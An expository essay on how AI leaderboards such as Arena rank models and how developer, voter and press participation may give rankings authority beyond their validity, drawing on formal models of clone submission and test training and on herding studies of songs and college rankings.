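# How Participation Gives AI Leaderboards Authority Beyond Their Validity

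## How an AI leaderboard works and how it can gain authority

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their score on a shared evaluation. The companies and laboratories that develop models use leaderboards to show how a new model compares with others, and buyers and journalists use them to find out which model is best. The evaluation is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical benchmark is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Every model answers the same questions, a script counts the right answers, and the model with the most ranks first.

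In a crowd-voted arena, visitors to a website type in whatever they like instead of using fixed questions, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking. The largest such site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, an academic project run mostly from UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026 its main table for text chat covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place, according to Arena (2026).

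A leaderboard like this can become the accepted measure of which model is best because it measures well, or because so many developers, voters and reporters take part that nobody in the business can ignore it, whatever it measures. The two cases look much alike from the outside.

Arenas arose because the older tests had stopped resembling what people did with chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the site, describes the usual benchmark as a fixed set of questions with known answers, popular partly because it is cheap and easy to repeat. But multiple-choice questions cannot capture an open-ended conversation. Fixed questions also leak into training data over time, so a model may have seen the answers. And many requests, such as for a poem or a travel plan, have no single right answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues,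 2025), a mostly very critical audit of Arena, gives much the same reason for its quick rise.

### From one vote to a published rank

A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, such as a request to reword a complaint to a landlord. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden, in a comparison called a battle. The visitor reads both answers, can continue the conversation if neither stands out, and votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but Arena excludes those votes from the public ranking, according to its *FAQ*.

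In March 2026 Arena also began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboard since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both biases.

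Arena discards some votes before calculating scores, such as those where an answer reveals which model wrote it or the user's voting pattern looks statistically odd. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table. Developers may also collect votes on unreleased models under code names. If a developer later releases such a model, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes.

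The obvious way to rank the models would be to count wins, but then a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a single number for strength, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. With strengths a and b:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

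The software finds the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most likely. It can then compare models that have never been paired. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, and B wins 60% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the method puts A's odds against C at 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a win rate of about 69%. This inference is only as good as the assumption that strengths line up on one scale and that nobody prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

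In its first months the site used Elo, the chess system, which adjusts a player's rating after every game. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study which found that Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on the settings users chose. Bradley-Terry has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the best choice for large datasets with an even number of comparisons per model. Arena's vote counts are very uneven, so it reweights the votes. In mid-November 2026, the top model had 4,273 votes and an old one ranked much lower had 194,909.

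What the public sees is the Arena score, which is the Bradley-Terry strength stretched onto a chess-like scale. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the research group's launch post, already used the chess convention of a logistic curve with base 10. With R for a model's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Turned round, this gives the gap in points for any win rate p:

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

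Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, reported in March that the first model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. The odds are 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. The logarithm of that is 0.14, and 400 times 0.14 is about 56 points. So nineteen places on the table came down to winning 58 battles in 100 instead of 50. By mid-November the distance had shrunk further: Arena listed the first model at 1526 and the twentieth at 1487, and a gap of 39 points means a win rate of just under 56%. (Only gaps carry information. Adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction.)

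Chance matters when margins are this thin, because the votes are a sample and a different set of visitors would have produced somewhat different scores. Arena therefore prints a 95% confidence interval next to each score. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score, meaning the score that unlimited votes from the same kind of visitor would give. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many votes. In the November table, the first model scored 1526 ± 10 and the second, with about five times as many votes, scored 1522 ± 5.

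Arena also gives each model a rank spread, the best and worst rank that the intervals allow, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. The leader's interval went as low as 1516, which was below the top of the second model's interval (1527) and the third's (1517) but above the top of the fourth's (1513), so the leader's spread ran from 1 to 3. The twentieth model's ran from 11 to 32. The rank column doesn't show ties, though, and a headline usually has room for only one number.

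### Validity, reliability and authority

Confidence intervals deal with reliability, which is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well a score measures what its readers take it to measure. Authority is the weight that developers, buyers, investors and journalists give a ranking in their decisions and reporting. A ranking can have any one of these properties without the others.

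The leaderboard score for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta released in April 2025, was reliable but had a validity problem, because the ranked version differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Many people had voted on that version. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's ranking code, gives its score an interval of only about 8 points either way, but that precision does not apply to the downloadable model.

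A leaderboard's scores can also be unreliable. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the gap might not have reflected a real difference, but a reader who looked only at the rank column would have thought one copy was better than the other.

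Judgments can be valid without having authority. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles again. The students spent three to five minutes on each and checked the facts with a search engine. Their verdicts on which answer was more accurate probably deserve more trust than a visitor's quick click, but nobody uses them to choose a model.

### The participation loop

Authority can also reduce validity. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Developers have more reason to optimize for the ranking itself as it becomes more important.

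The participation loop is a proposed explanation of how a ranking gains authority. A visible ranking attracts submissions from developers, and the submissions attract voters. Models and votes together attract press coverage, which influences buyers and funding. Money and prestige then attract more submissions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes and simulates a similar system, in which feedback loops connect developers, evaluators, consumers, funders, regulators and media. The paper presents its simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. The simulation assumes, for example, that capital flows towards high scorers. Each link in the participation loop needs its own evidence, because the loop fails if any link does.

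Frequent new listings are weak evidence that a leaderboard's visibility attracts submissions. Arena logged new models on at least one of its leaderboards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, but the log does not show who asked for each listing, and developers were releasing many models anyway. Better evidence would be a rise in submissions, beyond any rise in releases, after a leaderboard became more prominent, or variants that developers prepared for the leaderboard and never sold. If submissions only kept pace with releases, and obscure leaderboards got as many as famous ones, visibility would not be attracting submissions. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers also compete to be first within a class, not just overall, and point out that OpenAI submitted open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) that were clearly weaker than its flagship.

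Some early evidence suggests that submissions draw voters. In the site's first year, Chiang and colleagues reported recent traffic of 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when they added models or updated the leaderboard. In late summer 2025, a Google image model code-named "nano-banana" drew so much traffic that visitors were asking for pictures in a part of the site that could not make them, and Arena had to filter out those prompts. The spikes don't show whether people came for the model or for the publicity around it. A jump in voting when a model was added before any announcement would suggest that the model was the draw. If voting stayed level whatever Arena added, free access to good chatbots would be the more likely draw. Raw vote totals are a poor guide because the May 2026 change raised them without requiring more visitors.

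The effect of participation on press coverage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues write that Arena holds "enormous sway" over the media, citing stories in the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg. The two stories show that reporters noticed the site, but not that they noticed it because of the number of models or votes. Better evidence would be press mentions that grow with participation across several leaderboards of similar quality. The link would look weak if reporters wrote just as much about new models that had no rank to quote, or chose leaderboards regardless of size.

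Press coverage of a ranking may also affect sales and investment. Hays and colleagues state that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat arenas as a credible signal of quality, and cite an article for each, but this does not show that any of them spend money because of a ranking. The best evidence would come from a change in a model's rank without a change in the model, such as after Arena corrected its method. If sales or investment changed after the press reported the new rank, the ranking must have had some influence of its own, but it had little if buyers kept choosing by price and their own trials.

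Finally, money and prestige should lead developers to submit more models. Singh and colleagues found that developers with higher top scores also tended to have more models on the site and more battles. The loop would produce that pattern, but so would the fact that rich laboratories make more and better models. A fairer test would compare developers who narrowly took first place with those who narrowly missed it. If the winners gained money or prestige and then submitted more models than the near-winners, that would support the link between rewards and submissions. Arena also has a stake in developers' participation, since it is now a company that sells evaluations to them.

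### The rival explanation

Participation may also improve the ranking, as Arena claims in its FAQ: "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." On this view, a busier leaderboard's greater authority is justified because its measurements are better.

More votes narrow the margin of error in a leaderboard's scores. Adding models makes the leaderboard more useful to buyers, who can compare the products they are considering in one place. New questions from the public are also harder to train on in advance than a fixed test. The crowd judges answers reasonably well. When Chiang and colleagues compared its votes with those of graduate students serving as experts, the crowd agreed with an individual expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. They attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or missed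 factual errors.

More votes may not make a leaderboard more representative. If they come from the same kind of visitor, they only measure that group's preferences more precisely. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that questions typed into a chat site might not resemble use in business or specialist work. Adding models can also make the rankings less precise. In their simulations, the confidence intervals widened as the number of models rose, so a leaderboard with more models needs more votes to maintain the same precision.

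The loop and the rival explanation, that authority follows quality, can both be partly true, and a single burst of votes may well make the scores more precise and attract news coverage at once. The explanations predict different things only when participation and quality don't rise and fall together. Suppose two leaderboards measure equally well, but one is busy and the other quiet. People who know both should trust them about equally if authority follows quality, but should trust the busy one more if the loop is right. Or suppose someone exposes a serious flaw in the busy one. Its authority should fall if it depended on quality, but survive if it depended on developers continuing to submit.

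## Formal models of developers, rankings and the loop between them

A formal model lets researchers work out what a ranking rewards before they look for the effects in the world. They specify who takes part, what each party can do and what each wants, then work out, by proof or computation, how the parties would act. Because the results depend on these assumptions, a model can show that a link in the participation loop is possible, and under what conditions, but not that it exists. Four models from 2026 that are relevant to the loop cover submitting copies of an AI model, training for a particular test, competition among developers with different strengths, and a simulated market with customers and investors.

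### Submitting the same model twice

Hays and colleagues prove that, even if the voters are perfect, developers can have a reason to submit a kind of entry that makes a leaderboard less accurate. This contrasts with the rival explanation, in which new entries make a leaderboard more useful.

The players are developers, each with a fixed set of different models. A developer chooses how many copies of each model to submit publicly, at no cost, and the site can't tell a copy, or clone, from a new model. Every pair of models receives the same number of votes, s. Voters behave as the Bradley-Terry method assumes, with the same odds applying to all of them and each vote drawn independently. Unlimited votes would produce one correct ranking. Developers want one of their models to come first, either overall or in a class such as open-weight models, and they get nothing for second place.

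A clone gives a developer a second chance at a high score. It collects its own votes, so its score will differ slightly from the original's by chance, and the developer needs only the better of the two. In Arena's November table, the leader's interval of 10 points either way implies a standard error of about 5. The better of two independent scores with that error would be, on average, about 3 points above the model's true score, and neighbours in the top twenty were only about 2 points apart.

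A clone is also a new competitor. Its battles with the other models shift everyone's fitted scores, which may help or hurt the developer's original model. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift is small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The clone's main effect is then to give the developer another chance to win. One more copy raises the developer's expected payoff if the model has a real chance of winning a class the developer cares about and the developer also has a real chance of losing there. There is no such gain if the model has no chance of winning or the developer is already certain to win.

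The simplest case has n developers with one equally good model each, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them submits k copies, its chance becomes

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, five copies raise the chance from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%.

To estimate the gains on the real site, Hays and colleagues took Arena's tables from 1 January 2026, treated the published scores as true and simulated the votes. They gave one model at a time up to five clones and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. In the Expert, Multiturn and Coding categories, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single clone lifted some models by about 8 places on average. Gains were much smaller in the main text table, which had more votes per pair. The models that gained most had scores close to those of many others, while the very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

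*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports a related experiment from November. Adding ten copies of whichever model was most favourable to a target usually raised the target by 1 to 7 places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. If the copies are of somebody else's model, the target gets no extra chances of a lucky high score, so gains like these probably come from the change in competition. Including or leaving out a whole family of models also moved others by up to 4 places. The choice of models included may therefore affect rankings more on real sites than with ideal voters.

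Real voters disagree with one another. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) allows for this by starting from a distribution of users' rankings instead of one set of odds that everybody shares. Researchers already knew that clones could distort a Bradley-Terry ranking when tastes differ. Hays and colleagues add that clones benefit their developer even when voters share the same tastes, because votes are limited.

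Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models before seeing their scores. The site calculates scores as usual, but if a model outscores one or more models that its developer ranked above it, the site cuts its score to the lowest of theirs. Suppose a developer submits two clones and ranks A above B. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1510, B drops to 1500. If A scores 1510 and B scores 1500, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is whatever A happened to get, so entering B gives it no advantage.

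Only the new-competitor effect remains. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain at most O(1/√s) by doing anything other than submitting one copy of each model. The gain stays below some constant divided by the square root of the votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve the limit. The proof also requires a large number of models. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places.

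The rule resists clones whatever order developers submit, but its accuracy depends on what they know and whether they are honest. If they order their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, the corrected ranking stayed closer to the truth even with a fair amount of error in the developers' orderings. Honesty is harder to guarantee, because developers can have a reason to submit a false order. For example, a developer might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that might win the open-weight class. Placing the weaker model first ensures that an unlucky score for the closed model can't pull down the open-weight model. Applying the correction separately within each class removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in opposite orders in different tables.

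A live site would have a further problem, because a developer could submit clones one after another, see how each did, and keep placing the newest on top until one scored well by chance. A site could also replace exact ranks with groups of nearly equal models, which would change what developers compete for.

This analysis covers only public models, so it excludes the separate bias that arises when developers test variants privately and publish only the best score. Public clones alone are enough to break the connection between participation and quality. As a ranking becomes more important, developers have more reason to submit near-copies, which lengthen the table without giving readers new information. On a site with limited votes, the clones would also leave fewer votes for each pair of models, making the scores noisier and the next clone more valuable.

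### Training for the test

Developers can also climb the rankings by preparing a model for a particular benchmark, for instance by training it on questions in the same format. This can raise the score without making the model better at much else. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models the practice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond.

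The benchmark's designer moves first and sets the rules of evaluation. The developers then choose, all at once, how much extra training to do for that benchmark. Each model has an underlying capability, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. The score rises with capability and with benchmark training. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the training:

payoff = R(rank) − c(effort)

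Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Their first result is that if the developers reach an equilibrium, the ranking is in the right order and none of them is training for the test. The developer in last place gains nothing from test training that leaves it last, so it stops. The developer above it can then keep its place without such training, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the ranking.

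Often, though, no equilibrium exists. Suppose nobody is training. The developer in place r can pass the one above by training just enough to beat its score, and doing so pays whenever

c(effort needed to overtake) < R(r − 1) − R(r)

In words, moving up the ranking costs less than the extra reward. If this holds for even one pair of neighbours, the contest never settles. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B trains enough to overtake it. A then trains a little more and retakes the lead. B has no reason to pay for training that leaves it second, so it stops. A can then stop too, which lets B overtake it again. In their summary, Chen and colleagues state without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. But the theorem requires the inequality, so whether it applies to a given benchmark depends on rewards and costs that nobody has measured.

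A leaderboard's authority enters this model through the rewards, which represent the users, visibility and other benefits that come with a high rank. If greater authority widens the gap in reward between neighbouring ranks, it also makes overtaking more worthwhile. The pressure to overtake is greatest at the top if the winner takes everything, and at the cut-off if the prize is a place in the top ten. It is weaker if rewards decline smoothly from one rank to the next. Bunched scores add to the pressure because overtaking takes little effort, and scores bunch both on old tests that every good model passes and on new ones that every model fails. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines the related problem of whether a developer with a limited budget can reach first place in a ranking that combines many datasets by choosing some of them to train on.

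Chen and colleagues study a remedy in which the benchmark's designer gives every model the same amount of benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Because training has diminishing returns, a model gains little from more of it afterwards, so overtaking another model takes a lot of effort. A developer's own preparation also matters less once every model has had some.

They tried this on five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, treating size as a stand-in for capability. The benchmark was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without any common training for all the models first, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more.

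The larger figure is an extrapolation from curves fitted to runs of 3,000 steps, so it is best read as "a great deal more". The result also assumes that closing the gap on a stronger model does not get easier for a weaker one as the target score rises. The Qwen2.5 curves fit this assumption, but those models come from one developer and had much the same training. It might not hold for models from different developers. If a weaker model learned a benchmark unusually fast, extra training could place it above a stronger one.

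Tuning also takes computing power, and the result reflects both what a model could already do and how well it learns. The evaluator needs a way to train each model, which developers of closed models may not allow. A crowd-voted arena has no fixed test for which every model could be given the same tuning, although developers can still train their models to please its voters.

### Whether competition makes models alike

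Chen and colleagues reduce a model's capability to one number. With several capabilities, a shared ranking might also affect which ones developers work on, and a natural worry is that they will all chase the same target and end up with interchangeable models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, set out when this should happen. (Their Chen is Yiling Chen, and the tuning paper's is Yatong Chen.)

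In the model, developers divide their investment among capabilities such as coding, maths and science. Each developer has a production function, which describes how well the developer turns investment into each capability. A developer's payoff is its average win rate against rivals, with a fixed weight on each capability, minus the cost of the investment.

If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build the same mix of capabilities. Different strengths can lead developers to build different mixes, but they don't always. In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, and each is four times as productive as the other at a different one. Each invests only in the capability it is better at. In another example, the ranking gives one capability 65% of the weight, and two developers with very different production functions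 both invest only in that capability and end up with almost identical mixes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers care about win rate, not rank. A win rate rises smoothly as a model improves, while a rank jumps when one model passes another. Raman and colleagues show that if tiny differences in quality decided nearly every comparison, the payoff would also jump and the equilibrium could disappear. Chen and colleagues found the same instability with rewards for rank.

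Raman and colleagues then analyzed Arena's published scores from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organizations. The top of the table became much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin shrank by 53% over the tenth model, 61% over the twentieth, and 66% over the fiftieth. Developers listing more versions of their models can't fully explain this, because the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

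At the same time, some developers kept their specialities. The researchers took the score of each developer's best model in each of eight categories and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the category's average. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall strength would suggest, and Anthropic was consistently worse in the English category. If the side were random each quarter, hardly any combinations would stay on the same one for ten or so quarters. However, the quarters aren't independent, since one model can be its developer's best for several of them.

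Developers also improved more in categories where they were further behind. When a developer got a new top model, each extra 10 points of deficit in a category went with about 4.8 points more improvement there. Noise explains part of this, because an unlucky low score makes the next model's improvement look larger. A comparison of scores from two random halves of 116,257 battles showed that noise alone produced only about 1 point of apparent improvement for every 10 points of deficit.

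The usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. This is a broad group, since a model 150 points behind would still win about 30% of its battles with the leader. Traffic also became more dispersed between January 2025 and August 2026. The usual measure is the effective number of models, meaning the number of equally popular models that would give the same concentration. It rose 2.4-fold, and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold.

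These figures count against the idea that a shared ranking turns every model into a copy of the leader, and against the idea that the top-ranked developer takes the whole market. They are weaker evidence about whether developers all change in the same direction, because the comparison subtracts each category's average. If every developer had moved effort from creative writing to coding at the same pace, the results would not show it. The comparison measures only the size of the differences between developers, which first grew and then shrank.

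The data also don't show that Arena caused any of this, as Raman and colleagues point out. Developers might have caught up with one another without a leaderboard. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and software picks the model for some of its requests. Still, close scores at the top matter whatever caused them, because developers gain more from clones and benchmark training when a few points are worth several places.

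### A simulated market

The models so far leave out reporters and investors and take the rewards for a high rank as given. Dave and colleagues simulate the people and institutions who might supply those rewards. Their market has six developers, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 consumer segments. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The evaluator publishes benchmark scores, not crowd votes. Language models play the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, while in others they follow fixed rules. The consumers and media outlet always follow rules.

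Each developer's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to carry out tasks in several steps). A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these six levels plus some noise. A consumer segment's satisfaction is also a weighted sum of the levels, but its weights reflect what those consumers need. The score–satisfaction gap is a model's published benchmark score minus consumers' average satisfaction with that model, with the most weight given to consumers whose needs resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means that the score is higher than this weighted average satisfaction.

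Dave and colleagues built a mismatch between benchmarks and consumers' needs into their simulation. Reasoning has about 26% of the weight across the 13 benchmarks but only 18% of consumers' initial needs, while communication has about 17% of the benchmark weight and 27% of the needs. They also had developers direct their research based 80% on what benchmarks appear to reward and 20% on what consumers appear to want. Developers following this rule will put too much work into reasoning, so finding a gap is unsurprising. The simulation is more useful for seeing what changes the gap.

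The funding loop starts with consumers, who judge a model partly by its published scores and partly by experience. The weight on scores runs from 25% for cautious businesses to 85% for people who follow leaderboards closely. High scores therefore win market share, which brings in revenue and attracts funders. Corporate funders, for example, rate a developer by

market share × (1 + 0.5 × media sentiment) × (1 − incident risk)

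Media sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and the most favourable coverage gives a developer three times the rating that the most hostile coverage would. Venture capital funders look at growth in market share instead, and favour developers that aren't already dominant. The money pays for research that improves the abilities benchmarks measure, so scores rise again. Scores affect funding through market share and press coverage and don't appear in the funders' formulas, although the language models that play funders also have access to the leaderboard.

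Several effects weaken the loop. Research gains grow with the square root of the budget, so four times the money only doubles them, and they shrink as a model's abilities approach the maximum. Accidents also drive customers away. In one run, the market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident and had only partly recovered, to about 68%, by the end. How fast the leader pulls away depends on how strong the researchers made these effects.

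Their main experiment examined the effect of hiding test items, a common defence against training for the test. They compared markets where all 13 benchmarks were public with markets where all were hidden. When language models made the strategic decisions, hiding the items shrank the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap shrank on nine and widened on four.

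The widening comes from a difference between the public and hidden versions of a test. In the simulation, hidden items reward a somewhat different mix of abilities, and the change in the gap is roughly

ability × (hidden weight − public weight), added up over the six abilities

The Clinical Reasoning benchmark mostly tests knowledge. Its hidden version shifts some weight to reasoning, which developers have overinvested in because other benchmarks reward it. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. Moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its overall score by 0.02, even though neither the model nor its users' satisfaction has changed. If the score already overstated how satisfied users would be, it now overstates it by more.

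Dave and colleagues set the hidden weights by hand. When they hid the items but kept the public weights, the stable pattern disappeared. The result therefore applies to hidden tests that measure a different mix of skills from their public versions. Dave and colleagues didn't test whether any real benchmark does this. The choice of other benchmarks also matters. In rule-based runs that began with a test of specialist knowledge, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened.

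In the rule-based runs, the loop contributed little to the change in the gaps. At least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little from developers changing course in response to hidden tests. Developers' earlier research still mattered. Applying the two sets of weights to their starting abilities gave the wrong direction of change for three benchmarks, because research had not yet shifted those abilities towards what the tests rewarded.

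Dave and colleagues grade their assumptions by how much outside support each one has. They label how capital responds to scores and media sentiment as stipulated, meaning that they chose it without direct evidence, so the simulation can't count as evidence that money follows rankings. It also can't show what makes news, because the simulated media outlet is programmed to report large score gains, changes of leader and serious incidents. The researchers propose varying the media's attention in a future study. Developers can't enter or leave the market, so the simulation can't show whether a leaderboard with more participants gets more coverage.

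### Predictions to check against the world

In all four models, a leaderboard's authority is an input. Hays and colleagues fix the value of winning, Chen and colleagues fix the reward for each rank, Raman and colleagues fix the weight on each capability, and Dave and colleagues give each type of consumer a starting level of trust in published scores. The participation loop depends on authority growing as developers, voters and reporters join in. Evidence that this happens has to come from outside the models, though they can help identify where to look for it.

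If developers submit near-copies to improve their rank, near-copies should be most common in categories with few votes and close scores, and should come from developers who are near first place but not sure of getting it. Requiring developers to rank their own models in advance should reduce the number of near-copies. If near-copies were just as common where scores were far apart, developers would probably have some other reason for submitting them, such as offering customers a choice of speed and price.

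When a prominent leaderboard adopts an obscure benchmark, researchers can test whether developers respond by training for it. If developers do, new models' scores on it should rise faster than their scores on similar tests that no leaderboard adopted, and giving every model the same tuning should remove much of the difference. If the ranking stays the same after this tuning, training for the test probably did little to distort it.

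New categories on Arena could show whether a shared ranking steers research. If it does, developers should improve more in an ability after it gets its own public table than in a comparable ability without one, and those furthest behind should improve most. If each developer instead kept improving mainly in its existing specialities, its own strengths would seem to matter more than the ranking.

In the simulated market, press coverage affects funders directly, so when the press reports a developer's rise in rank, the developer should find it easier to raise money, even if it gains no new customers. When a benchmark replaces public items with hidden ones, its scores should usually move closer to what users report about the same models, though they may not if the hidden items test different skills.

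Two equally good models can land several places apart by chance, and researchers can use such cases to test the loop as a whole. If the higher-ranked model attracts more users, coverage and money, and keeps them after further votes correct its score, the ranking has created an advantage that the model's quality can't explain. If the advantage disappears when the score is corrected, people were probably treating the ranking as a measurement and changed their minds when it changed.

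## Experiments showing that visible rankings create their own success

A model at the top of a leaderboard may attract users because it is good or because it is at the top. To separate the two, researchers have to hold quality constant and change only what people see. The best-known studies that do this are from outside AI, on songs, colleges and mobile games. Some are randomized experiments, and others are natural experiments, in which a publisher or company changed something for its own reasons and researchers measured how people reacted.

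### Copying other people's choices

Herding means choosing something because other people have visibly chosen it. It is hard to detect in an ordinary market, where a song may be popular simply because it is good. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times.

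The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands that hardly anybody knew. Participants picked a song from a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time.

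A song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts served as the measure of its quality. That is quality in a narrow sense, meaning what this audience liked when left alone, but it's close to what a crowd-voted arena tries to measure. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have done well in all eight worlds, apart from chance. For each song, the researchers calculated

unpredictability = average of |share in world j − share in world k| over all 28 pairs of worlds

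To see how much shares would vary by chance, they made the same calculation for random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Shares differed significantly more between the worlds than between those halves. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, with popular songs getting a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one.

Quality still limited the results, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, so even a very good song could not be sure of becoming a hit.

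In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a leaderboard, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. Comparisons between the two runs are less secure than comparisons between groups within each run, because the participants differed. In the first run 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubted that this had much effect.

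The participants heard each song before deciding whether to download it, so they could judge it for themselves. But half of them played no more than one song, so the counts may have worked largely by influencing which songs people chose to play.

A related experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

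### The rank apart from the information in it

A download count is informative, since other listeners' choices are a reasonable guide to what is worth hearing. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2011) examines whether displaying a rank has an effect beyond the information behind it. It uses the college rankings of the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which has at different times printed explicit ranks for some colleges and listed others alphabetically.

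When the magazine printed ranks, a college that moved up one place received about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had data on the colleges' quality and an explanation of the ranking method. With effort, readers could have worked out the ranks from this information, but apparently few did, or few cared about ranks they had to work out themselves.

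*Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) reports that Luca and Smith, in the later journal version of their study, used changes in the magazine's formula to separate the effect of rank from that of quality. Such changes can move a college up or down without anything changing on campus. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman give the effect as 1% to 2% per place.

Meyer and colleagues found that even a page break affected applications. The printed guide always had one after the top 50 colleges. The study compared colleges on either side of the break, using 2,613 observations from 2004 to 2013, each covering one college in one year. Applications dropped by 2% to 6% just past rank 50, but the overall quality score the magazine printed for each college showed no matching drop. By Luca and Smith's lower figure, being on the first page raised applications about as much as moving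 up two to six ordinary places.

The drop at rank 50 was larger in the earlier years, when students seem to have relied more on the printed guide. This suggests that the page break caused it, though in principle the cause could be something else, such as colleges advertising themselves as "top 50". There were no similar drops at cut-offs that shouldn't have mattered to readers, and only weaker signs of one at rank 100.

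These effects are modest, and no institution doubled its applications by appearing on a more prominent page of the rankings. They are also limited to applications, which are easy to send, and students may think harder before they enrol.

### Rankings that shape their own ingredients

A ranking that affects what people choose can also affect the next ranking if those people supply some of its data. University rankings are a good place to look for this effect because many include a survey of academics' opinions.

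Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, studied the world ranking that the *Times Higher Education Supplement* launched in 2004. Academics listed up to 30 universities that they considered leaders in their area, and the results made up 40% of a university's overall score. The ranking didn't exist yet when academics answered in 2004, but those who answered in later years could have seen it.

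The study covered 197 universities over the first three years. Among universities with the same reputation score in 2004, one that ranked a standard deviation higher overall, because it did better on things like citations or staff numbers, scored 0.35 standard deviations better on reputation in the 2005 survey. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between universities.) The effect of the 2004 ranking fell to 0.20 by 2006, and the 2005 ranking had essentially no effect on reputation in 2006.

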